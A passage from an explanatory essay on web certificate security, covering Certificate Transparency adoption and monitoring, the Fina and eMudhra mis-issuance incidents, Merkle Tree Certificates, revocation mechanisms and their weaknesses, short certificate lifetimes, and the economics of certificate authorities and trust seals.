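| 1 January 2015 | Chrome | Timestamps for new EV certificates, or Chrome would not show the badge |
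| 30 April 2018 | Chrome | Timestamps for all certificates issued after this date |
| 15 October 2018 | Safari and other Apple software | Timestamps for all certificates issued after this date |
| 4 February 2025 | Firefox 135 on desktop computers | Timestamps for certificates from CAs in Mozilla's root programme |
| November 2025 | Firefox 145 on Android | The same |

Google first required logging only for EV certificates. Chrome still loaded a site normally if its EV certificate wasn't logged, but it didn't show the EV badge, which hardly any visitors noticed. CAs charged a premium for that badge, though, so they had to connect their systems to the logs to keep selling EV certificates. When Google later extended the requirement to ordinary certificates, many CAs were already connected to the logs.

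Google announced in October 2016 that the general requirement would start a year later, then postponed it to April 2018. Chrome 68 began showing the warning page that July. The requirement never applied to certificates issued before the deadline, so nobody had to replace one early. Until shortly before the deadline, CAs could issue certificates lasting up to 39 months, and the last of these would have expired by the middle of 2021. Google had already required the CA Symantec to log all its certificates from June 2016 as a penalty for mis-issuance.

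In *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, Stark, Sleevi and colleagues (2019) combined data on how many sites supported CT with reports from Chrome on how often users ran into CT errors. They found wide adoption with minimal breakage and few warnings. Several of the researchers worked on Chrome and had helped to run the rollout, so they were not neutral. But widespread breakage would have been hard to hide from the people who ran the websites, and Apple went ahead with its own requirement a few months after Google.

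Mozilla began requiring logging almost seven years after Google, but Firefox users got some of the benefit in the meantime. CAs issue the same certificates for both browsers, so nearly all the certificates Firefox users encountered were already in the logs. But those users weren't protected from an attacker who deliberately kept a certificate out of the logs.

### The trouble with reading everything

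Once every certificate is in a log, someone has to read the log. A domain's owner is in the best position to do this because she knows which certificates she ordered. An outsider who sees a new certificate for a bank usually can't tell whether the bank ordered it.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, tested five services that monitor the logs. They collected about three million certificates for 6,000 popular websites from 88 public logs, then queried each service for the certificates of the same sites. None could be relied on to return the complete set, and for some domains even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete.

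Owners could in principle avoid these services by reading the logs themselves. Li and colleagues calculated that this meant processing about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, every day, which is far more than a typical small business can handle, and the logs have grown since. So a shop that wants to know about false certificates has to trust a monitor, just as its customers have to trust a CA. A careless monitor does less damage than a careless CA because it can only miss a false certificate, not create one.

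The study is seven years old, and the services may have improved. It measured gaps in what the services returned and did not find a real attack that went unnoticed because of one. But the Fina case involved this kind of gap, at a company that runs its own monitor.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Fina, the Croatian CA, issued its first unauthorised certificate for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 on 18 February 2024 and its twelfth on 26 August 2025. All twelve went into public logs. Cloudflare's timeline shows that Fina revoked five of them within about half an hour, including four within five minutes. It revoked another four after 19 to 42 days. The other three, the oldest issued in May, were still valid when the incident was first reported in September.

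The quick revocations suggest that people at Fina were cleaning up after their tests and probably didn't think the certificates were dangerous. The certificates also named an invented organisation called TEST D.D. and domains such as test1.hr, many of them unregistered. Anyone who had opened one of these log entries would have seen that something was wrong.

Someone finally did at the start of September 2025:

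- **1 September:** a post on the forum Hacker News pointed to a possible unauthorised certificate.
- **2 and 3 September:** two people reported it to Cloudflare through its programme for security bugs. Cloudflare's staff misjudged both reports.
- **3 September:** Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, set out the evidence on Mozilla's public mailing list. Cloudflare's team saw this message and declared an incident about an hour later. That evening Microsoft told Cloudflare it was blocking the certificates.
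- **4 September:** Fina revoked the last three.

Cloudflare gives three reasons it missed the certificates. Its monitor failed to send alerts for certificates that named an IP address, such as 1.1.1.1, instead of a domain name. Its staff could not have kept up with the alerts anyway, because Cloudflare manages an enormous number of names, constantly gets new certificates for them, and had not built good enough filters. The alerts were also so noisy that Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its own domains.

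The second reason is the most worrying for other companies. A bug like the first is easy to fix once found, but any large organisation gets many legitimate certificates, often through several suppliers, and the person reading the alerts may have no complete list to compare them with. A company can't automatically separate false certificates from real ones until it knows exactly what it has ordered.

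Detection also depended on luck, because most DNS clients, the programs that look up addresses through services like 1.1.1.1, don't require certificates to be logged as browsers do. An attacker could have used an unlogged certificate from Fina to impersonate Cloudflare's service to those programs, and nobody would have been able to find it. Fina seems to have considered publication part of the mistake. When it explained the mistake to Cloudflare, it added that "as such they were published on Certificate Transparency log servers". Cloudflare reasonably replied that the error was signing the certificates, not publishing them.

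The logs were very useful once people looked at them. Fifteen minutes after declaring an incident, Cloudflare had a list of nine of the twelve certificates. It then searched the logs for all its other names and found no other unauthorised certificates. Nobody could run such a search in the Indian case of 2014, and Google had to rely on a count it knew was wrong.

Within two days, readers of Mozilla's list had used public search tools to find more faulty Fina certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle, and others for private network addresses and names with spaces in them. One reader, Wayne, said that a full list of Fina's errors would take a while. These readers had no access to Fina's systems and no official role. Fina's auditors were supposed to review a sample of its certificates, and Unmitigated Risk argues that they should have caught at least one of the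 faulty ones.

CT put certificates into public view and made the investigation quick and thorough. But it failed as an alarm for eighteen months, even though the victim was one of the companies in the world best equipped to notice. Unmitigated Risk adds that nobody knows how many attackers have stayed away because the logs would expose them. That effect could be large, but it can't be measured.

### Weak keys that nobody tested

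A more serious failure came to light in October 2026. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that the Indian CA eMudhra had generated eight of its private keys with too little randomness. Anyone could forge a certificate for any website, and software that still trusted those keys would accept it. A security researcher reported the problem to Google on 17 October. According to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*, the certificates had been public for about eighteen months by then.

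Domain owners' monitors could not have been expected to catch this, because they search for the owners' names and these certificates named a CA. The fault was in the keys, so someone had to test CAs' keys for weakness to find it.

CT did protect browser users in another way, by making forgeries public. A forger with one of eMudhra's keys could sign a certificate for a bank, but Chrome would still have required timestamps, and getting them would have put the forgery in public logs. Programs that don't check for timestamps had no such protection. Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) reports that there was no evidence of misuse as of 21 October, and that a protection built into the major browsers would have exposed an attack on their users. Nine days later, Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) examined evidence of attempted exploitation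 and how much of the internet was still exposed.

### Why logging spread

EV and CT were both meant to stop people from trusting the wrong site, and the same few companies decided what happened to both. Four things could explain why CT did so much better: users don't have to do anything, a few browser makers can enforce it, they introduced it gradually, and domain owners have a reason to read the logs.

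Enforcement probably mattered most. A CA that refused to log its certificates after April 2018 would have been selling a product that didn't work in Chrome. The number of CAs is limited, and they all deal with the same root programmes. Each could meet the requirement for all its customers at once by changing its own software, so most website owners didn't need to know that CT existed.

CAA records limit the CAs that may issue certificates for a domain. Like Certificate Transparency, they work without any help from visitors. But each domain owner has to create a record, nothing breaks without one, and few owners have set one up. Wide adoption therefore requires both that users have nothing to do and that the work falls on a small number of organisations that lose business if they don't do it.

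The history of the timestamps fits this explanation. CT allows websites to deliver them outside the certificate. One way is to attach them to a separate message about whether the certificate is still valid, which requires some cooperation from the site's server. Ristić (2026), in *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates*, notes that Chrome was dropping this method from May 2026 because so few sites used it.

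The gradual rollout made enforcement possible. A browser that blocks thousands of legitimate sites will lose users to one that doesn't, so even Google could not have required logging for all certificates at once. Starting with EV certificates and exempting older certificates let Google threaten to block unlogged ones without disrupting users' access to many sites.

Domain owners' interest in the logs explains less about adoption, since CAs would have had to log their certificates for Chrome even if no owner had ever looked. But that interest matters a great deal to whether the logs are useful, and the results so far are mixed. Li and colleagues found the monitoring services unreliable, and Cloudflare had never turned on alerts for some of its own domains. In September 2025, the alarm was raised by volunteers who had no stake in 1.1.1.1 beyond curiosity and public spirit.

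### What logging costs

Keeping the logs running is hard work. Ristić calls CT enormously successful at making certificates visible, but also fragile: "If CT breaks, all issuance breaks." A CA that can't get timestamps from the logs can't issue certificates that browsers will accept.

In 2021 a single bit flipped in one entry of Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert, possibly because of a cosmic ray. DigiCert had already signed a root hash that depended on the damaged entry, so the real certificate no longer matched the tree. DigiCert could not repair the log without breaking the hash function, and had to stop adding certificates to it. A log that let its operator fix such an error would also let a dishonest operator change past entries.

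The logs are free for visitors and domain owners. Most log operators are CAs and large technology companies, including Google and Cloudflare, which have their own reasons for wanting the system to work. Their bills will rise as certificate lifetimes fall, because there will be more certificates to log. A site that replaces its certificate only when it has to needs about two a year under the current 200-day limit, and will need about eight under the 47-day limit that starts in 2029.

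Logging a certificate makes every name in it public, including names that a company would rather keep private. One of the Fina certificates that readers found listed "spoint2013", which looks like the name of an internal server running Microsoft SharePoint 2013, and that information is useful to anyone planning to break in. In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) created new subdomains whose names appeared only in the logs, and strangers began probing them within minutes. A company can reduce the exposure with a wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain without listing them, but then one stolen key affects all of those names.

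Attackers can also use the logs to choose a CA. Unmitigated Risk points out that a record of past mistakes shows which small CAs have poor controls. Root programmes can read the same record and act on it before attackers do.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

A large enough quantum computer could break the signatures that certificates use today, and the replacements are much bigger. The next version of the system grew out of this problem. According to Ristić, a public key or signature now takes as little as 64 bytes, while in ML-DSA-44, one of the new post-quantum algorithms, a public key takes 1,312 bytes and a signature 2,420. A typical secure connection begins with two public keys and five signatures, which total 448 bytes with the smallest current algorithm and 14,724 bytes with ML-DSA-44.

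Connections that start with that much data are slower, and some fail. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that roughly 5% fail once the opening exchange passes 10 kilobytes. Cloudflare argues that the overhead of post-quantum certificates has to become low enough for everyone to use them by default.

CT accounts for a good part of the extra data, since two of the five signatures usually come from logs. *Merkle Tree Certificates*, the draft standard by Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), therefore combines issuing and logging into one step. The CA adds each new certificate to its own Merkle tree and signs the root, which may cover millions of certificates, rather than each certificate. Browsers receive trusted roots through background updates. When a browser visits a site, the server only needs to send the certificate's contents and an inclusion proof.

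This saves a lot of space. The CA's signature and two log timestamps would take 7,260 bytes with ML-DSA-44. Cloudflare and Google ran an experiment with 1,000 domains and half the users of a test version of Chrome, and the largest inclusion proof was 512 bytes, or 16 hashes. In *MTC experiment early results*, Valenta expects proofs of 700 to 800 bytes at the scale of the whole web.

It also removes the option of leaving a certificate out of the log. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says that one of these certificates can't be issued without being included in a public tree. But the tree is only really public if other people see the same one, and a dishonest CA could still prepare a separate tree for its victims. To counter this, the draft has other organisations, called cosigners, check that each new version of the tree extends the last one and sign it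 too. The first experiment had no outside cosigners, according to slides on transparency.dev. Apple's policy is stricter. Ivezic's *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (2026) reports that it requires three cosignatures and limits certificates to seven days.

Google announced its timetable in February 2026:

- **During 2026:** the experiment with Cloudflare, in which an ordinary certificate backs up every new one in case something goes wrong. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, also invited organisations to apply from July to test their systems with Chrome.
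- **First quarter of 2027:** the first public Merkle Tree Certificates. Google is inviting organisations that already ran an accepted CT log before February 2026 to issue them, because they have shown that they can keep such a service running.
- **Third quarter of 2027:** a separate root store for quantum-resistant certificates, open to other CAs.

The plan was still on schedule in December 2026, when Google said in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that the certificates should be available very early in 2027 and that most other major browsers had announced support. Let's Encrypt has chosen the same design. According to Zorz's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026), Cloudflare is setting up a CA to issue the certificates and has applied to four root programmes. Cloudflare will then issue and log the certificates, host many of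 the sites that use them and run a monitor, so independent cosigners will be more important.

Ristić worries mainly about complexity. A browser may take several days to receive the root that covers a new certificate. Until then the server has to send a larger version of the certificate with signatures, and it also needs an ordinary certificate for older browsers. Every server will have to keep up to three kinds of certificate and work out which one each browser can use.

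Monitoring should become easier, because each log will contain the certificates of a single CA, without the precertificates and duplicate submissions that fill today's logs. But domain owners will still have to recognise which certificates they didn't order. Google is exploring a system in which CAs would publish their evidence that an applicant controlled the domain, so that anyone could check it. With such a system, outsiders could have seen, without asking Cloudflare, that nobody had proved control of 1.1.1.1.

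## Revocation: why withdrawing a certificate often had no effect

Finding a false certificate helps people only if their browsers then stop accepting it. When Fina revoked the last of its certificates for 1.1.1.1 in September 2025, their signatures still matched and their end dates were still in the future, because revoking a certificate does not change it. A bank has the same problem if a thief copies its server's private key. The bank can report the theft and its CA can revoke the certificate within minutes, but the thief can still fool any customer whose browser has not received the revocation.

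### Lists and live queries

The older way to publish revocations is a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file of the serial numbers of certificates a CA has revoked. A browser downloads the file and looks for the site's certificate in it, so it may have to fetch thousands of entries to check one site. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, collected 2,800 of these lists and found that entries averaged 38 bytes. Half of the lists were under 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. The list for the median certificate was 51 kilobytes, and the largest list, from Apple, was 76 megabytes. Keeping a copy did little to reduce downloads, because nearly all lists expired within a day.

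The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets the browser ask the CA about a single certificate instead of downloading a full list of revoked ones. The CA returns a signed answer, usually under a kilobyte, that the certificate is good, revoked or unknown. But the page has to wait for the answer. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, put the median delay at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet.

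OCSP also reduces privacy, because each query shows the CA which site someone at a particular internet address is visiting. Mozilla's *CRLite* points out that browsers typically send these queries unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read them too.

### How an attacker gets past the check

When a browser gets no answer to a revocation check, it can either accept the certificate anyway (soft-fail) or reject it (hard-fail). Browser makers nearly always chose soft-fail.

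In ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), Langley tested how browsers respond when revocation checks fail. He put a small program between his browser and the internet that allowed connections to secure sites but answered every revocation query with an error. Internet Explorer 8 loaded the test site with no sign of trouble, even though it had an EV certificate. Safari gave no sign either. Chrome on Windows and Mac showed a small mark that Langley expected many people to ignore. Firefox on Windows removed the EV badge, but Langley didn't notice until a reader told him.

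A thief who has the bank's private key can produce the same error on purpose:

1. He sets up a wifi hotspot in a café and diverts a customer's connection to his own server.
2. His server presents the bank's real certificate and uses the stolen key to prove that it belongs there.
3. The customer's browser asks the CA whether it has revoked the certificate. The query passes through the hotspot, and the thief blocks it.
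4. The browser gets no answer and loads the page.

The thief can't use a stolen certificate unless he can intercept the customer's traffic, and if he can do that, he can usually block the revocation query too. A government that controls the cables into a country is in the same position. Langley compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", since it works only when nobody is attacking.

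Some attackers can't block the query, for example because they are close to the website and far from its visitors. In 2011 Langley thought revocation would work against them, but he had changed his mind by the time of ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Such an attacker can save a "good" answer from before the revocation and send it with the certificate until the answer expires days later. If he controls the domain's DNS settings, he can also pass a CA's domain check and get a new certificate, then get another from a different CA when the owner has that one revoked. Public logs would now show the owner each new certificate, but she could respond only after the attacker had obtained it.

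### Why browsers did not insist on an answer

Hard-fail would have stopped the thief in the café, but it would also have blocked legitimate sites whenever a CA's server was unreachable. Hotel wifi was one common cause, because many hotels make guests log in on a secure page while blocking everything else, including the CA's server. A guest's browser would refuse to open the login page until it had checked the certificate, which it couldn't do until she had logged in.

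A failure at the CA would have affected far more people. Langley asked readers to imagine that Verisign, then a major CA, had corrupted its revocation database and needed six hours to rebuild it. Under hard-fail, all its customers' sites would have gone down at once, and some owners might have given up on secure connections. Attackers could also have taken a large part of the web offline by flooding one CA's servers with traffic, and Langley doubted that CAs could afford to defend themselves.

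Liu and colleagues disagreed because they thought hard-fail would warn users about a real risk and encourage customers to put pressure on unreliable CAs. They also argued that CAs could cope with heavy traffic by using content delivery networks, which keep copies of files on servers around the world. Let's Encrypt later did this with capacity donated by the network company Akamai, and handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*).

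That is a good answer to Langley's point about cost, but it doesn't help the hotel guest. It also leaves many sites dependent on a few companies. Let's Encrypt had issued about half of the certificates in Tehrani and colleagues' survey of popular domains, so under hard-fail an outage there could have made about half of those sites unreachable. No browser maker wanted to be the first to adopt hard-fail, because a user who can't open a page in one browser but can in another will blame the first.

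### What Heartbleed revealed

In April 2014 the discovery of the Heartbleed bug gave researchers a chance to see how revocation worked in practice. The bug was in OpenSSL, the encryption software on a large share of web servers, and it let strangers read parts of a server's memory that could include its private key. Owners usually couldn't tell whether anyone had taken their key, so the safe course was to create a new key, get a new certificate for it and have the CA revoke the old certificate.

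Liu and colleagues found about 5 million valid website certificates in 74 scans of the whole internet from October 2013 to March 2015. Before the Heartbleed bug became public, CAs had revoked just over 1% of the certificates that had not yet expired. By March 2015 they had revoked over 8%, mostly because of the bug. The figure should have been higher, since earlier research cited in the paper found that, a month after the news broke, only about 13% of the site owners who needed to revoke a certificate had done so.

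The researchers then built 244 test cases and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser both made every check and rejected every certificate it couldn't check. The table shows how the main browsers handled an ordinary website's own certificate.

| Browser in 2015 | Did it ask about revocation? | What it did without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 11 | Yes | Rejected the certificate |
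| Safari 8 on Mac | Yes | Usually accepted it |
| Firefox 40 on desktop | Only by OCSP | Accepted it |
| Chrome 44 on desktop | Only for EV certificates | Accepted it |
| Safari on iPhone; Chrome and the built-in browser on Android; Internet Explorer on Windows Phone | Never | Accepted it |

The results for phones were the worst. A person who used her phone for banking had no protection from a stolen key until the certificate expired, even if the bank and its CA had done everything right. Liu and colleagues assumed that the companies wanted to save data and battery power. That can't explain everything, because the Android browsers asked websites to include a revocation answer with their certificates, which needed no extra connection, and then loaded the page even when the answer was "revoked". (The researchers could not get their tests to run in Firefox for Android.)

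Internet Explorer 11, a major browser, had adopted hard-fail for websites' own certificates, so hard-fail can't have been quite as impractical as Langley suggested. But Liu and colleagues did not measure how often it blocked honest sites.

Site owners said they had little reason to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked whether a certificate had been revoked, and browser makers said they had little reason to check because owners rarely revoked them.

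### Lists from the browser maker

Google had already started to bypass CAs' servers. In 2012 Langley announced that Chrome would receive a list of revoked certificates, called a CRLSet, through the same channel as its software updates. The browser can look up a certificate in its own copy without delay and without telling anyone which site the user is visiting. An attacker can still block the updates, but he has to keep doing so from the moment of the revocation, which is much harder than blocking one query during the attack.

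Liu and colleagues found, however, that CRLSets had included only 0.35% of about 11.5 million revocations, and only 41 of 392 even for the 1,000 most popular domains. Google had deliberately left most revocations out because companies often replace certificates for routine reasons, when nothing has been stolen. Langley had hoped that CAs would mark the important revocations so that Google could send only those, but by 2014 he admitted that this mostly hadn't happened. According to Mozilla, about half of all revocations in 2025 still came without a specific reason, and CRLSets held about 35,000 of some 4 million, or roughly 1%.

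Mozilla's alternative, CRLite, covers every revoked certificate that appears in the Certificate Transparency logs. The complete CRLs come to about 300 megabytes, far too much for a browser to download every day, so Mozilla compresses them with filters. A filter is a compact test that matches every revoked certificate but also some good ones. Mozilla needs the logs to know which good certificates to test, so that it can find these mistakes in advance and add a second filter that corrects them.

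Firefox downloads an average of 300 kilobytes of CRLite data a day, half the size of Chrome's much less complete list, and updates it every 12 hours. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users with Firefox 137 in 2025 and later brought it to Android. As more browsers switched to CRLite, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds. Starting with version 142, Firefox stopped sending OCSP queries for DV certificates.

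Revocation now works fairly well for Firefox users. The CA/Browser Forum requires a CA to revoke a certificate and publish the revocation within 24 hours of a report that someone has stolen its key. If Firefox's next update takes another 12 hours, the stolen key should stop working there about a day and a half after the report. But someone has to notice the theft first, and the CA has to meet its deadline. Several CAs have missed it when revoking on time would have inconvenienced their customers.

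Ochtman says in *Upki* that on Linux only browsers check whether a certificate has been revoked, while Windows and macOS have system services for it. An AI agent that runs on a Linux server and contacts other companies' systems directly would therefore not normally check either. Ochtman and others are building a tool to make Mozilla's revocation data available to any program. The blog post *upki preview for ubuntu* (2026) describes an experimental version that people could try in July 2026.

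### Stapled answers and the end of OCSP

Another remedy, called stapling, kept OCSP but had the website's server, instead of the visitor's browser, query the CA. The server gets a signed answer from the CA every few days and sends it to each visitor along with the certificate, so visitors don't have to wait for the CA and it doesn't find out who they are.

Stapling makes an honest site faster, but a thief can leave the answer out. The browser then has to ask the CA itself, and the thief blocks that query as before. To prevent this, CAs could mark a certificate Must-Staple, which told browsers to reject it if it arrived without a fresh answer. Even then, the thief could keep using a good answer from before the revocation until it expired, which can take up to ten days under the Forum's rules.

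Few site owners used either feature. Only about 3% of the certificates in Liu and colleagues' data were served exclusively by servers that supported stapling, although they estimated that their method missed some of these servers. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* says that a very small percentage of its customers asked for Must-Staple. As with CAA records, owners had to turn these features on, and nothing broke if they didn't.

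Let's Encrypt stopped accepting requests for Must-Staple in May 2025 and turned off its OCSP service on 6 August. Aas gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of who visited which site, but a court or government could have ordered it to. The service also took considerable resources to run every year. The Forum had made OCSP optional for all CAs in 2024, and other CAs have followed more slowly. Google's CA postponed the change to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

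Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as certificate revocation lists (CRLs). Few programs will download these for every connection, so its revocations protect people mainly when a browser maker collects the lists and passes them on.

### Certificates that expire within days

Langley had suggested a simpler solution in 2011, which was to make certificates valid for only a few days. To revoke a certificate, the CA would just stop renewing it.

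A browser compares a certificate's end date with the clock on the user's device and warns the user if the date has passed. Expiry is in effect a hard-fail check that doesn't depend on anyone else's server, so there is no query to block. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) calls the enforcement of validity periods "incredibly reliable" and says that CRLs and OCSP do not protect people adequately at the internet's current scale.

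In that ballot, the Forum's members agreed to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in stages. The first cut, in March 2026, lowered it from 398 days, and the last will lower it to 47 days in 2029. The first rules, in 2012, had allowed certificates to last five years. Apple proposed the ballot. All four browser makers and 25 CAs voted in favour, five CAs abstained and nobody voted against.

The ballot also shortens how long a CA can rely on an old check that the applicant controls the domain, from 398 days to 10 by 2029. This matters when a domain is sold, because the seller may still have a valid certificate that neither the buyer nor the CA thinks to revoke. Under the old limit, the seller could have impersonated the buyer's site for more than a year.

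Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. As of July 2026, its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* still gave 90 days as the default, and the vast majority of its certificates lasted that long. Since May 2026, customers have been able to choose 45-day certificates. Let's Encrypt will cut the lifetime of all its new certificates to 64 days in February 2027 and to 45 days in February 2028, according to heise's *Web PKI*, a German news report.

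In January 2026, Let's Encrypt announced that anyone could now request certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). It has no plans to make these the default. The Forum lets CAs choose whether to offer revocation for such short certificates.

The table shows how long a thief could use a stolen key if revocation had no effect. The average assumes that theft is equally likely at any point in the certificate's life.

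| Certificate | Longest exposure | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One year, with soft-fail | 365 days | About 6 months |
| 47 days | 47 days | About 3½ weeks |
| Six days (160 hours) | 6 days and 16 hours | 3 days and 8 hours |

CAs can no longer issue one-year certificates for public websites, but the last ones issued before the maximum lifetime was cut in March 2026 will not expire until April 2027.

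The figures also hold only if the owner creates a new key each time she renews. Langley noted that she doesn't have to, since only the certificate needs to change. But if she keeps the old key, a thief who has copied it can use the new certificate, because the site sends that certificate to every visitor. A new key doesn't help if the thief still has access to the server and can steal it too.

If someone reports a theft promptly, CRLite is faster than waiting for even a six-day certificate to expire. Short lifetimes help more when nobody notices the theft, and they protect people whose software doesn't check for revocation.

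### What short lifetimes demand

A company can replace one certificate by hand every year, but doing it every month across hundreds of servers is likely to cause outages. Let's Encrypt originally chose a 90-day lifetime because it was short enough to encourage automation but still allowed manual replacement. Replacing certificates by hand will be impractical for most organisations when lifetimes are 47 days, and it is unworkable at six days.

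Short-lived certificates also leave automated systems less time to recover from a fault. Ristić (2026), in *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available*, explains that a site with a 90-day certificate typically renews it after 60 days. If its software tries once a day, it has about 30 chances before visitors start seeing warnings. A six-day certificate is due for renewal after about four days, which leaves around three chances, so someone has to be available at weekends. Visitors whose clocks are wrong may also see warnings, although Ristić hasn't heard complaints about this for a couple of years.

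The CA has to be available too. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours because some of its own new certificates were missing fields, according to Encryption Consulting, which advises companies on certificates. Even a site with a six-day certificate would have been unaffected, since the certificate would have had more than 60 hours left when the site first tried to renew it. An outage of three days could take such a site offline. Langley's objection to hard-fail therefore applies to short lifetimes as well, except that sites have days to recover before they go offline. They have much less time with the one-day certificates that Google's CA offers. A site owner can reduce the risk by arranging for a second CA to take over if the first one fails.

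### Files that outlast their certificates

Expiry works for websites because the browser checks the certificate when the server uses it. But people may check the signature on a photograph or a program years after it was signed. Suppose a camera signs a photograph with a six-day certificate, and a newspaper receives the file a month later. If the newspaper's software rejects expired certificates, every photograph signed this way will fail the check within a week.

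If the software accepts them, the newspaper needs independent evidence of when the camera signed the file, because a thief with the key could put any date on a forgery. It also needs to know whether anyone had stolen the key by then, so revocation records have to last as long as the files do. The Forum's rules for websites let a CA remove a revoked certificate from its list once the certificate has expired, since no browser would accept it anyway. Camera makers can't treat old revocations as irrelevant, as Nikon found when it had to revoke its cameras' certificates in 2025.

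Live queries are more useful for files than for websites. Someone who emails a victim a malicious program usually can't also intercept the victim's connection to the CA, so Langley thought checking for revocation made sense in that case, even with soft-fail.

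## Symantec, Entrust and Let's Encrypt: what keeps issuers careful

Revocation and short lifetimes limit the damage from a bad certificate, but CAs still have to check applicants properly and act when something goes wrong. That work costs them money and can annoy customers, who can buy from a competitor instead. If a careless CA gives a fraudster a certificate for a bank's domain, the bank and its customers bear the losses, even though they may never have heard of that CA.

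Paying more for a strict certificate authority (CA) wouldn't protect a bank from careless ones, because any trusted CA can issue a certificate for the bank's domain. The bank also has trouble telling which CAs are strict, because their certificates look the same as those from careless CAs.

### What buyers were paying for

Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers have little reason to offer one. In *The Inconvenient Truth about Web Certificates* (2011), Vratonjic, Freudiger and colleagues surveyed the million most popular websites and applied this idea to CAs. A CA earns more by selling more certificates, and a website owner who can't judge security may as well buy the cheapest.

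One study found 2,071 unexpired certificates that relied on MD5, a hash function whose weakness researchers had shown how to exploit to forge certificates. All came from a brand owned by VeriSign, the largest certificate authority. VeriSign's contract capped its total liability for damages at $5,000.

CAs were more diligent when it brought in money. Only 7% of the trusted certificates in the survey had expired, probably because CAs pressed their customers to renew. But 74.5% were on sites whose domain names they didn't cover, often because a hosting company used its own certificate for all its customers' sites. Website owners had to install certificates correctly themselves, and CAs earned nothing extra by helping them.

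But prices did not fall as the theory predicts. In the early 2010s three companies issued about three quarters of the web's certificates, and they weren't the cheapest. VeriSign charged about $1,000 for an EV certificate and had 63% of that market, while GoDaddy charged about $100 and had 5%. Large customers were paying for extras such as malware scans and help managing many certificates, and for a respected name to point to if something went wrong.

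Browser makers could hardly remove one of the biggest CAs without breaking a large part of the web. That made these CAs a sensible choice for a cautious company, but it also gave them less reason to fear punishment.

### Seals that attracted the wrong sites

Online trust seals show how badly certification can go when the applicant pays and the certifier checks little. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy, and in 2006 each charged up to several thousand dollars a year.

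Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared their member lists with safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor, using a sample of about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on test computers and checked for spyware.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
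|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is useful only if it is more common on good sites than on bad ones. TRUSTe's seal was on 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. Seeing it therefore multiplied the odds that a site was trustworthy by about 0.45, so visitors would have done better to treat it as a mild warning. In the Aachen figures, by contrast, seeing the EV badge multiplied the odds that a site was genuine by 17.5.

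Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer appeals most to the people its provider least wants. Bad drivers, for example, have more reason than good ones to want generous car insurance. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because people already trust it, while a site that plans to flood its visitors with junk mail gains a lot. If the certifier doesn't turn such sites away, they will make up a growing share of its members. None of the sites TRUSTe listed in 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, but by January 2006, 3.4% of the sites on TRUSTe's full list were.

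TRUSTe's members still did worse than other sites when Edelman allowed for popularity, and when he compared only sites with download pages and sign-up forms. Such sites can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways, which might have made TRUSTe's members look worse than they were in the full comparison.

The study has two weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. SiteAdvisor also measured things that TRUSTe had never promised to check, since TRUSTe's rules dealt with privacy policies and did not forbid spyware or limit the number of emails. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour. TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed and every successful one had to change something first. But TRUSTe also looks lax by its own records, which list 3,416 complaints from 2003 onwards. None of them led it to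 require a member to change anything.

BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and its members seem to have been slightly safer than average, although with only three bad sites the difference could be chance. It also had a backlog of applications and issued only 631 privacy seals before closing the scheme to new members, while the lax certifier carried on.

Adverse selection is less of a problem for ordinary web certificates because they make no promise about conduct. EV certificates also seem to have avoided it, because they were much rarer on phishing sites. But CAs had the same reason as TRUSTe to go easy on paying customers, and some CAs had very large ones.

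### Symantec's test certificates

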